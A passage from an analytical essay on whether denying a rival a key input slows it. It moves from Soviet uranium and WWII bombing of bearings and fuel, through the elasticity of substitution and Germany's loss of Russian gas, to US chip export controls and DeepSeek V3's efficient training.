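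Chernyshev also argues that the Soviet Union would have gained little by making the bomb a priority before August 1945, because it had no uranium. This is convincing for the last two years of the war, when the government was already looking for ore and the German stocks and the Saxon mines were still behind German lines. It is less convincing for 1940, when Soviet scientists were asking for money to prospect. If the government had opened more mines then, Kurchatov might have had more than seven tons in 1945, although the German invasion would have interrupted the work.

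Uranium was only one of several problems. In 1945 the Soviet government planned to test a bomb in 1947, but the test came about two years late. Chernyshev ranks making enough pure graphite as the second hardest technical problem in building the first reactor. The complex in the Urals needed 45,000 construction workers. Graphite production and construction went on at the same time as the mining, so their delays overlapped with the delay from the uranium shortage.

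Spying saved time on other parts of the project. By the end of 1942 Kurchatov had read more than 200 intelligence reports on the American programme. Chernyshev considers intelligence crucial until 1945 and Soviet work more important after that. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the first Soviet bomb.

Intelligence also influenced how much uranium the project needed. In 1943, after hearing that Fermi's reactor in Chicago had worked, Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium, which meant finding enough uranium to fill a production reactor. He probably chose well, because the first Soviet plant for separating uranium-235 delivered nothing until November 1949, and its first product was only 75 per cent pure. But spies could not supply 196 tons of uranium, and by shortening the research and design, they made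 it more likely that the project would have to wait for ore.

### The gap at the end of 1949

Chernyshev puts the Soviet Union's uranium supply in 1949 at 86 per cent of the American supply, and its accumulated total at a quarter of the American total. The gap in plutonium was far wider, with 19 kilograms on the Soviet side and about 950 on the American, a ratio of one to 50.

That gap came mainly from the American head start with reactors. The United States had four production reactors by 1949, and three had started in late 1944 or early 1945. The Soviet Union had been running one for about 18 months. An extra shipment of ore in 1949 would not have closed the gap, because the Soviets also needed more reactors and time to run them.

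Chernyshev writes that the United States had 235 atomic bombs in 1949, while the American government's declassified count is 170. The 950 kilograms of plutonium would have made only about 153 Nagasaki-size cores, so by either count, some bombs must have used less plutonium or used uranium-235 as well.

The Soviet figure of 19 kilograms is harder to check because, as Diakov (2011) notes in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever declared how much plutonium it had made for weapons. An independent estimate for the end of 1951 comes from the radioactive waste that the Urals complex dumped in the Techa River. The complex had released about 300,000 curies of strontium-90 by then, and a reactor makes about 3.3 curies of it for every gram of plutonium. That implies about 91 kilograms of plutonium, which *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*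 rounds up to 100. This would be several times the 1949 stock, but only about a tenth of what the United States had produced two years earlier.

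## 1943 to 2022: what economists learned about cutting off an input

In the late 1940s, American analysts inferred that a shortage of good uranium ore would delay the Soviet bomb by years. The US Army Air Forces had reasoned in much the same way when it bombed Germany's ball-bearing factories in 1943. Investigators had explained why those raids achieved so little by September 1945, a year before American intelligence first estimated when the Soviets would have a bomb. Economists later generalized the explanation, and Russia's cut-off of gas to Germany in 2022 tested it on a much larger scale.

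### Ball bearings in 1943

A ball bearing uses a ring of steel balls to let a shaft turn with very little friction. Tanks, aircraft, guns and submarines needed ball bearings, and about half of Germany's came from factories around one town, Schweinfurt.

The American committee that studied bombing targets knew that an enemy could adapt. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history, lists the questions the committee asked about each industry, including how much the enemy needed at a minimum, allowing for stockpiles and substitutes, and how soon the loss of a factory would weaken the front line. A slow effect would give Germany time to adjust. Air force analysts had already noticed that people who run an industry tend to confuse what it uses with what it needs. American railway experts told them that any loss of capacity would have serious effects, but on further study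 the analysts estimated that the country could lose almost a third of its rail capacity without harming the war effort.

The committee's conclusions were still optimistic. In March 1943 it reported that destroying about sixty targets, and keeping them out of action, would gravely impair the Axis war effort in Europe and "might paralyze" it. None of its members specialised in industrial engineering. They assumed that German industry was organised much like American industry, a mistake similar to the one Houghton finds in Groves's forecast for the Soviet Union.

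On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and 36 were lost. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a government body that examined German factories and captured records, found that Schweinfurt's bearing output in September was 35 per cent of its earlier level. If the town had made half of Germany's bearings, the country had lost about a third of its production. On 14 October, another 228 bombers severely damaged the plants again, but 62 were lost, and the air force did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

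The German government put one official in charge of recovery, with unlimited priority for workers and materials, and he spread production over more places. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machines inside them. Manufacturers had large stocks of bearings and redesigned equipment to use other types wherever they could. *Supplement to “What If?”* (2022), a collection of cases that nine economists compiled during the dispute over Russian gas, adds that Germany imported bearings from Sweden. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its old level despite further raids. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

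Germany couldn't fight without bearings, as the planners believed, but it could fight for a few months with a third fewer, and that was what they needed to know. The raids are weaker evidence about what a sustained attack would have done, because the Allies dropped only about 12,000 tons of bombs on the industry, half of one per cent of their total for the war, and the long pause in the raids came just when the damage was worst.

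### German fuel in 1944

The attack on German fuel the following year is the clearest case in which denial worked. Germany made most of its fuel synthetically, and all its aviation gasoline came from 13 large synthetic plants and three smaller producers that started in 1944. American bombers began attacking them on 12 May. According to the Strategic Bombing Survey, the plants' total output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September, and aviation gasoline output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

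As it had with bearings, the government appointed an official with overriding priority. The official used up to 350,000 workers for repairs and new construction. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. After a second raid, it reached 75 per cent of capacity by early July. But this time the bombers kept coming back. They attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, more than on the entire bearing industry. From the first raid to the end of the war, Leuna averaged 9 per cent of capacity.

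Germany used up nearly all its fuel stocks in about six months. The air force cut pilot training, and the army's December 1944 offensive depended on capturing Allied fuel. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks had no gasoline to move, so the Soviets overran them.

Fuel was a better target partly because fuel plants were too large and complex to break up and move quickly. The Allies also had far more bombers than in 1943, and fighters that could escort them all the way. Germany lost its main alternative supply when the Soviet army took the Romanian oil fields in August. It had already made many of the easier savings, such as reserving gasoline for the military. By the end of the war, up to 500,000 civilian vehicles were running on gas made from wood, according to the *Supplement to “What If?”*.

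The same attacks cut German output of synthetic nitrogen from about 75,000 tons a month to 20,000. Nitrogen goes into both fertiliser and explosives. The government first cut supplies to farms, which had been getting 54 per cent of the nitrogen, and so protected ammunition production until about the end of 1944. By then there was little left to take from farms, so the output of explosives fell and factories began filling shells partly with rock salt. Synthetic rubber output fell to about a sixth of its wartime peak, but the Survey found no sign that the army was short of rubber before the war ended.

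A bomber can also attack a factory again after the enemy rebuilds it, which neither an export control nor a buyer such as the Combined Development Trust can do.

### Olson on essential uses

The American economist Mancur Olson studied why bombing and blockades so often disappointed the people who ordered them. He wrote an article on bombing targets in 1962 and a book, *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage*, in 1963. In a column for VoxEU, the economist Mark Harrison summarises Olson's answer as being that planners mistakenly looked for essential goods instead of essential uses.

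Most goods have many uses, some much more important than others. A government short of ball bearings can keep them for aircraft engines and put plain bearings, which have no balls, in machines that run well enough with them. Olson thought that Germany had used a large share of its ball bearings where plain ones would do. The first part of any loss therefore falls on the uses a country can most easily give up. The country can also move workers and machines from less important industries to replace the missing supply.

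Olson applied this even to food. He argued that an extra dollar's worth of food is worth about as much to a country at war as an extra dollar's worth of anything else. If food were worth more, the government would gain by moving ships and workers into supplying it, and would keep doing so until the difference disappeared. He wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury".

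Harrison's main example was Britain, which relied on foreign sources for nearly two thirds of its calories before the Second World War. By 1942 it was importing food at about half the rate of the war's first nine months, and extra home production made up only part of the loss. But calories per person stayed about the same throughout the war, and the government never rationed bread or potatoes during the fighting. Some countries that entered the war growing nearly all their own food did worse. He explains that they were poorer and so had fewer luxuries to give up, or that their markets were too poorly connected to move food where people needed it.

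Olson thought economic warfare could work. He expected it to fail mainly against a rich economy that lost only part of its supply, and he gave German fuel as an example of a loss too large to absorb. In *Economic Warfare*, Harrison (2023) similarly concludes from the two world wars that such measures work slowly but are powerful in the end.

The Soviet Union in 1945 should have been an easy target by Olson's first condition, because it was poor and had almost no uranium in minor uses that it could give up. But it could take workers, money and machines from the rest of the economy and use them to get more uranium. Unlike the Soviet Union, a country with a million AI chips has less important uses it could give up.

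### The elasticity of substitution

In his 1962 article, Olson criticised planning models, including those of the economist Wassily Leontief, that assumed production requires inputs in fixed proportions. In these models, if each tank takes 50 bearings, cutting the supply of bearings to a tenth also cuts tank production to a tenth.

Economists measure how far a producer can depart from the recipe with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If an input's price rises by 1 per cent compared with other inputs, a producer trying to keep costs down will use about σ per cent less of it relative to the others. At zero, the producer cannot replace it at all. A standard formula then gives the output that remains after a cut:

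Y = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output as a fraction of its normal level, X is the fraction of the denied input still available, and a is that input's share of total costs before the cut. ρ is σ rewritten to keep the formula short. The formula assumes all other inputs stay at their normal level. It reduces to Y = X for any cut when σ = 0, and to Y = X^a when σ = 1.

Suppose an input accounts for 10 per cent of costs and a rival loses 90 per cent of it, so a and X are both 0.1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and X^ρ is 10. The bracket is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 = 1.9, and output is 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent of normal. The table gives results for other elasticities and smaller cuts. The last column shows how long a normally two-year project would take after the 90 per cent cut, if its speed is proportional to output.

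| σ | Output after a 20% cut | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut | Two-year project after a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 10% | 20 years |
| 0.25 | 97% | 84% | 21% | 9.3 years |
| 0.5 | 98% | 91% | 53% | 3.8 years |
| 1 | 98% | 93% | 79% | 2.5 years |

An analyst who treats an input as an absolute chokepoint assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is zero. Because σ can't be negative, any error in this assumption makes the predicted delay too long, though overlooking some other obstacle may offset the error.

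Even when the elasticity is low, denial can be very effective if the cut is deep. At σ = 0.25, losing half of the input reduces output by 16 per cent, while losing nine tenths reduces it by 79 per cent. This matches Olson's condition that a country must keep part of its supply. It may also explain much of the difference in effect between Germany's loss of a third of its bearing production and its loss of 97 per cent of its aviation gasoline. At any elasticity below 1, a complete and permanent cut would eventually stop output.

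The elasticity also rises with time. A glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it can rebuild the furnace over several months, as German firms did in 2022. Producers keep every option they had on the first day and gain new ones as they replace equipment, train workers and find suppliers. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle. An analyst who projects the third year's damage from the first month's will therefore tend to overestimate it. Stocks also help, because they keep a factory running while its engineers look for a substitute.

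A private company stops substituting when the extra cost exceeds what its product is worth. A government that wants a bomb at almost any price can continue well past that point, as the Soviet Union did with its very poor ore. In the formula, this means using more of every other input. Doubling them all after the 90 per cent cut raises output from 53 to 69 per cent of normal at σ = 0.5, but changes almost nothing at σ = 0.25. A government's willingness to spend therefore helps only if the money can buy adequate substitutes.

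Broadberry and Harrison's *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (2025) reviews three centuries of cases and finds that countermeasures blunted economic warfare but cost the target a good deal. It also finds that economic warfare worked best alongside military force.

### Rare earths in 2010

In 2010 China, which was almost the only supplier of rare earths, in effect stopped exporting them to Japan. These metals go into magnets, electronics and polishing powders. Japanese companies responded much as Olson would have predicted. According to the *Supplement to “What If?”*, which draws on work by Gholz and Hughes, glassmakers that needed the rare earth cerium for polishing began to recycle it. Some headphone makers that had used rare earths only because they were cheap stopped using them completely.

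New supplies took longer. Alternative producers entered the market after two years, even though they had begun investing long before the embargo. When prices later became unstable, the Japanese government kept one of them in business with a long-term contract.

The case shows that companies look for substitutes quickly, but it is weak evidence of how Japan would have coped with a complete and lasting cut. Some researchers doubt that China fully enforced the embargo, and it eventually eased. If Japan had needed new mines to replace all of its supply from China, two years would have been a serious delay.

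### Russian gas in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia. On 7 March, Bachmann, Baqaee and seven colleagues forecast in *What if?* that losing Russian energy would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 per cent in the short run. Output had fallen by 4.5 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic.

Many people in industry and government disagreed. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called this use of mathematical models irresponsible. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. Germany decided to keep buying the gas, but Russia began cutting deliveries sharply in June and shut the main pipeline at the end of August.

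*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) traces much of the dispute to the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily other inputs can replace gas. Gas accounted for about 1 per cent of German spending. At that share, a 20 per cent cut in gas lowers output by 20 per cent if σ is 0, but by only 2.7 per cent if σ is 0.05. Even a slight ability to substitute removes most of the loss when the input's share is so small. If the share is 2 per cent, the loss at σ = 0.05 rises to 4.5 per cent.

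Company managers were often right that their own plants couldn't run on less gas. They expected the damage to spread, as less gas led to less glass, fewer bottles and less medicine. But a country can adapt even if each factory's need for gas is fixed. If a fertiliser plant closes, farmers can buy imported fertiliser, and companies that use little gas keep working. So economists generally find higher elasticities of substitution for a whole economy than for a single plant.

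The economists also had a way to check a forecast without knowing σ. If gas is very hard to replace, buyers will bid its price up enormously, and its share of national spending will rise. They estimated the loss as

loss ≈ (s + Δs/2) × |ln m|

where s is the share of spending that went on imported gas before the cut, Δs is the increase in that share, and m is the fraction of gas imports that remains. With 70 per cent of the gas left and the share rising from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, the loss is about 1 per cent. If the share rose to 20 per cent, the loss would still be under 4 per cent. By this formula, a loss of 12 per cent would require gas to take about two thirds of all German spending. The formula leaves out the further damage when people cut their spending and companies lay off workers, so it doesn't refute the higher forecasts by itself. Later models that included these effects gave losses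 of up to about 3.4 per cent.

The German economy grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. From July 2022 to March 2023, gas consumption was about 20 per cent lower than in earlier years, and industry used 26 per cent less. Production fell by nearly 20 per cent in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, but only slightly in others. Gas rose to about 4 per cent of national spending, close to what the economists had assumed.

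These results fit the low forecasts much better than the high ones, but they aren't a clean test. The forecasts compared Germany with and without a cut-off, and nobody can observe how Germany would have done if the gas had kept flowing. Two of the retrospective's three writers had also worked on the original forecast. Germany had until late summer to prepare, although Moll and colleagues calculate that if Russian deliveries had stopped in March, its gas storage would still have been about 25 per cent full at the end of the winter.

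Germany adjusted partly through substitution and partly by buying gas elsewhere. The loss of Russian gas removed 41 per cent of its earlier consumption, but extra imports from countries such as Norway and the United States replaced 33 percentage points of that. The formula measures the effect of having less of an input, and Germany avoided most of that reduction. To deny a rival uranium or chips, a country also has to control the other sellers.

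### Applying the formula to a weapons or research programme

Hassan (2023), commenting on the retrospective in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, warned that such forecasts assume that prices and incentives still work. When gas becomes expensive, millions of people look for ways to use less without being told to. A secret state programme has no such market. Its managers can demand scarce materials ahead of everyone else, but they may waste them, or hide a problem from their superiors instead of solving it.

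A bomb project is also more like a single factory than a whole economy. It can't close its reactor and import plutonium, so its elasticity is probably closer to what engineers would estimate for a single plant. But its managers have some choices that a plant manager lacks, such as a different reactor design or a separation plant instead of a reactor.

The damage also depends on the input's share of costs. Gas was about 1 per cent of German spending, while an AI developer spends a much larger share of its budget on computing. At σ = 0.5, a 90 per cent cut leaves output at 53 per cent of normal if the input makes up a tenth of costs, but at 18 per cent if it makes up half. Germany's experience with gas is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI company would cope with losing most of its chips, even if the elasticity were the same.

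When an input's share of spending is low, the formula can also underestimate the effect of a cut. Raw materials accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives 89 per cent of normal output after a 90 per cent cut, but a production reactor with a tenth of its uranium can't sustain a chain reaction and makes no plutonium. The formula assumes that output falls smoothly as the input runs out. For a first reactor load, it is more useful to compare the amount required with the stock and yearly inflow.

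Research can also change the formula. If engineers invent a method that needs half as much of the input, an elasticity (σ) measured before the invention won't predict the result, because they are using less of the input rather than replacing it with something else. Chinese work on chips and training methods may include both substitution and inventions of this kind. Even without an invention, analysts rarely know σ for a new technology in advance, and they can explain almost any outcome afterwards by choosing a value that fits.

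## 2018 to 2023: the chip controls and the lead they were expected to give

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, and in early May it announced that it had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. The ban showed how quickly cutting off all American supplies could stop a single company, and it gave other Chinese companies a good reason to stockpile chips.

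American officials also wanted to keep China from getting EUV lithography machines. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. The Americans pressed the Dutch to stop the sale, the licence expired in mid-2019, and ASML never delivered the machine.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. TSMC in Taiwan could still make the processors Huawei designed. A year later the department claimed authority over Huawei-designed chips that foreign factories made with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, 16 months after the first listing.

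Huawei used the time to buy parts, and its inventories grew by nearly three quarters in 2019, to about 167 billion yuan ($24 billion). The stockpile delayed the effect of losing TSMC, but the loss still did Huawei serious harm. Its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, though this was partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a broader aim in a speech on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

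Sullivan did not say how many years that lead would be or when China might catch up, and his aim had no end point from which to calculate a delay.

Sullivan's main evidence that controls could work came from Russia. He said the restrictions of early 2022 had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and that controls could degrade an adversary's capabilities over time. But he also described China as "willing to devote nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States. Groves had written in 1945 that Soviet ore was usable only if the Soviet government ignored the cost, and Sullivan seems to have assumed from the start that China would ignore cost too.

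Along with denial, Sullivan supported investment at home, which can also widen a lead by speeding up the leader. He praised a new law that put $52 billion into American chipmaking and research, which he called a larger investment than the real cost of the Manhattan Project.

The Commerce Department gave narrower reasons in the rule it issued three weeks later. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. The bureau intended to "limit" China's ability to obtain or make the chips for such uses. It did not predict how far behind Chinese chips or AI models would fall.

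After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had for decades rested on the assumption that China was a few steps behind and that the American lead would last. He was describing a long period, so this does not show that he believed it himself in 2022. A government sure of its lead would have had less reason to issue the October rules.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

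The rules covered both finished chips and the means of making them. They restricted a chip only if it reached two limits at once. The first was for processing: the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip doing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly that:

300 × 16 = 4,800

The second limit applied to any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions.

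For factories, the bureau set its limits by type of chip. They appear in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022):

| Type of chip | American suppliers need a licence if the Chinese factory makes |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | Non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below |
| DRAM (working memory) | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
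| NAND (storage) | 128 layers or more |

A non-planar transistor rises above the surface of the chip. The nanometre figures for logic chips are now names for generations of the technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The bureau would presume against granting licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, even if the equipment was foreign. The law firm Gibson Dunn called the combination an "effective embargo" in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022).

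Most of the controls took effect almost immediately. Those on equipment began on 7 October, those on American staff on 12 October and those on chips on 21 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replied to critics who wanted more notice that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts. The bureau had anticipated stockpiling, but its precaution did little good for chips because Nvidia soon had a legal replacement.

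### The A800 and H800

Commerce had already written to Nvidia in August 2022, requiring a licence for its A100 and H100 chips and for any future chip that matched the A100 in both processing and link speed. Nvidia therefore knew roughly what the limits would be before the bureau published them. It warned that about $400 million of quarterly sales were at risk.

Nvidia's first replacement, the A800, was essentially an A100 with slower links. Euronews (2022) reported a rate of 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600. The rule also covered any chip that a user could reprogram to reach the limit, and Nvidia said nobody could do this with the A800. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a version of the newer H100. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that the main change was to cut the link speed by about half (*Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*).

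The table compares the chips with the limits of 2022. Nvidia's published speeds, multiplied by 16 bits, give the processing scores.

| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Link speed in gigabytes a second (limit 600) | Needed a licence for China under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | About 5,000 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | About half the H100's | No |

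The H800's processing score was more than three times the rule's threshold, but Nvidia could sell it freely to China because it transferred data to other chips at a rate below the rule's separate limit.

Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model. Wayne Lam of the research firm CCS Insight told Reuters that the A800 was a significant downgrade for a large data centre, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. The Taipei Times (May 2023) reported that industry experts estimated the H800 would take 10 to 30 per cent longer than Nvidia's best American chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs.

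A 100-day training run would then take 110 to 130 days. A developer could recover much of that time by buying more chips, and Chinese engineers later found ways to send less data between chips. The limit made training a model in China more expensive but was unlikely to put a Chinese developer years behind.

The Financial Express reports in *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, expected the H800 to cut the training time of its largest AI system from 11 days to four. Even under the controls, Tencent could buy faster chips than it already had, though they were slower than those it could have bought otherwise.

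The gap in the rule may have been partly deliberate. According to Asia Financial, American officials wanted to avoid a shock so great that China would abandon American chips and work harder to make its own. That aim is reasonable, but it conflicts with keeping the largest possible lead, because a chip good enough to keep Chinese customers loyal to Nvidia is also good enough to train a strong model.

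### Buying ahead of the next rule

Some Chinese buyers had stocked up on chips before these limits existed. The investment fund High-Flyer, which later founded the AI company DeepSeek, had about 10,000 A100s by the time the first rules came out.

Larger orders followed once companies expected the rules to tighten. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the other $4 billion was for deliveries in 2024. In raw speed, 100,000 A800s equal about 31,500 H100s, so if their slower links did not reduce performance, the first batch could have supported about three large training runs at once, each on the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. The four companies had other uses for the chips, but the order was a large addition to China's stock.

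Chinese chip factories also bought equipment before the controls took effect. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own equipment controls in 2023, and the Dutch ones did not fully stop sales of the restricted DUV machines until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. Part of the increase came from ASML filling older orders rather than from a rush to beat the deadline.

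In November 2023, after the next American revision, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company would have to look for domestic alternatives to Nvidia's chips for training, according to Fortune (2023). But he told investors that Tencent had enough H800s to develop at least two more generations of its main model. The new rule would start to hurt Tencent only when that stock ran short or became obsolete.

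### The revision of October 2023

The bureau announced the revision on 17 October 2023. It had learned that chips the first rule did not cover could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It therefore dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It kept the processing limit of 4,800.

Without a second test, a designer could have made several smaller chips that each stayed below 4,800. The bureau prevented this by adding a limit on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls now applied to data-centre chips that met either of these conditions:

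- a processing score of 4,800 or more
- a score of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more

An A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had split it into three equal chips, each would have scored about 1,660, far below 4,800, but all three would still have needed a licence because their density would have been the same. Splitting it into four would have brought each chip below 1,600 and outside the rule, but users would have had to link four times as many chips. Exporters of some slower chips had to notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

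The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* also lists a worldwide licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, which the revision introduced because some had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The revision extended the chip controls to other countries under an American arms embargo and restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The bureau added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, to the Entity List.

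The chip rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits on its data-centre chips applied immediately. This probably stopped most of the $4 billion of deliveries planned for 2024. But Chinese companies had already had a year to buy A800s and about seven months to buy H800s.

### What people predicted

The most sweeping claims came within days of the 2022 rules. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the United States was strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". He was describing the policy's aim, not predicting its success. A Chinese-language Twitter thread, translated by the analyst Jordan Schneider, claimed that the loss of American staff had reduced Chinese chip manufacturing to zero overnight.

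The companies that sold to China expected the controls to speed up Chinese self-reliance. Peter Wennink, the head of ASML, said in 2021 that a country shut out by export controls would learn to make everything itself within 15 years. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in May 2023 that if China could not buy American chips it would build its own. Both men had a commercial reason to oppose the controls, though they also knew the technology and their customers well.

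The bureau received similar warnings in the public comments on its 2022 rule. One commenter thought China would probably manage to develop and produce more advanced chips, "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". Another expected China to explore every workable way of staying at the frontier of AI, and the pressure on it to grow as foreign chips improved. A third wrote that the rules had already significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of materials.

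The bureau did not deny that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap. It replied that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not manufacture, and that it would adjust the controls as China's abilities changed. The controls thus relied on a chokepoint that the bureau admitted might not last.

The table lists these statements with a few others and shows how each one stood at the end of 2023. It includes the government's stated aims to make clear they were not forecasts.

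| Date | Who | What they expected | Time given | At the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Wennink | Controls would lead China to make all its own chip technology | 15 years | Not due until 2036 |
| April 2021 | Morris Chang, founder of TSMC | Chinese chip factories were five years behind TSMC | An estimate of the gap at the time | About right for SMIC's best phone processor |
| September 2022 | Sullivan | An aim, to keep the largest possible lead | None | Not a forecast |
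| October 2022 | Bureau of Industry and Security | An aim, to limit China's access to advanced chips | None | Not a forecast |
| October 2022 | Thread translated by Schneider | Collapse of Chinese chip manufacturing | Immediate | Wrong |
| November 2022 | Lam | The A800 would be a significant downgrade for large data centres | Immediate | Plausible, but Chinese companies still ordered about 100,000 |
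| By early 2023 | Commenter on the 2022 rule | China would make advanced chips, later and at higher cost | None | Borne out for a phone processor |
| April 2023 | Brad Smith, president of Microsoft | The gap between leading American and Chinese AI was months, not years | An estimate of the gap at the time | Unsettled, because no Chinese model had clearly matched GPT-4, released that March |
| May 2023 | Charlie Chai, analyst at 86Research | Chinese AI companies saw the handicap as small and manageable | None | Reasonable until the H800 was banned |
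| May 2023 | Huang | China would build its own chips if it could not buy them | None | Under way, with Baidu ordering 1,600 AI chips from Huawei in August |

Of these predictions, only Wennink's has a date. In the 1940s Groves and many others said how many years the Soviet Union would need, so the test of August 1949 could prove them wrong. A prediction that China will be slower has no date, and almost any Chinese chip can count as evidence for or against it. The officials of 2022 were more careful than Groves, but their caution also made their policy harder to test.

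Chang was talking about factories and Smith about AI research, so they were not contradicting each other either. Chinese developers could be months behind in models while Chinese factories were five years behind, as long as the developers could train on Nvidia's chips.

### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro phone on sale without advance notice. TechInsights, a Canadian chip analysis company, took one apart within days and reported that SMIC had made its processor at the 7-nanometre generation without EUV machines. The October 2022 rules had tried to cut off equipment to any Chinese factory making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, and 7 nanometres is two generations more advanced than 14.

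TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the rules. The phone was more surprising because its processor was far more complex and Huawei needed enough of the chips to supply a product on general sale.

Sullivan told reporters on 5 September that he would not comment on the chip until the government knew more about it, but that the United States should in any case continue with narrow restrictions based on national security. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wanted to end all exports of American technology to Huawei and SMIC.

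Two weeks later Raimondo told another House committee that she had been upset by the news, but that the government had no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". She did not say how many chips that meant. She was distinguishing between being able to make a chip at all and making it in quantity, which Groves and the CIA had often failed to do. But Huawei was already selling the phone to the public, so SMIC was clearly making more than laboratory samples.

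In December Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Congress that the processor performed worse than the one Huawei had used years earlier, and that the controls were therefore slowing China down. Her comparison was fair, since TSMC had made the processor for Huawei's 2020 flagship phone at 5 nanometres, a generation ahead of the new one. But the gap reflects the harm from losing TSMC in 2020. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the 2022 equipment rules, which had not prevented SMIC from supplying a 7-nanometre processor ten months later.

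## 2024 to 2026: training good models with less computing power

In late December 2024 DeepSeek, which High-Flyer had started the year before, released a language model called V3. It had trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s, the Nvidia chips with slower links that Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company did this.

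### How V3 saved computing power

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies them by its parameters, layer after layer. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. V3 is instead a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 37 billion, or 5.5 per cent.

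Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 405B, a dense model from the American company Meta. Google researchers had used the mixture of experts in large models before the chip controls existed, but DeepSeek used smaller experts and more of them.

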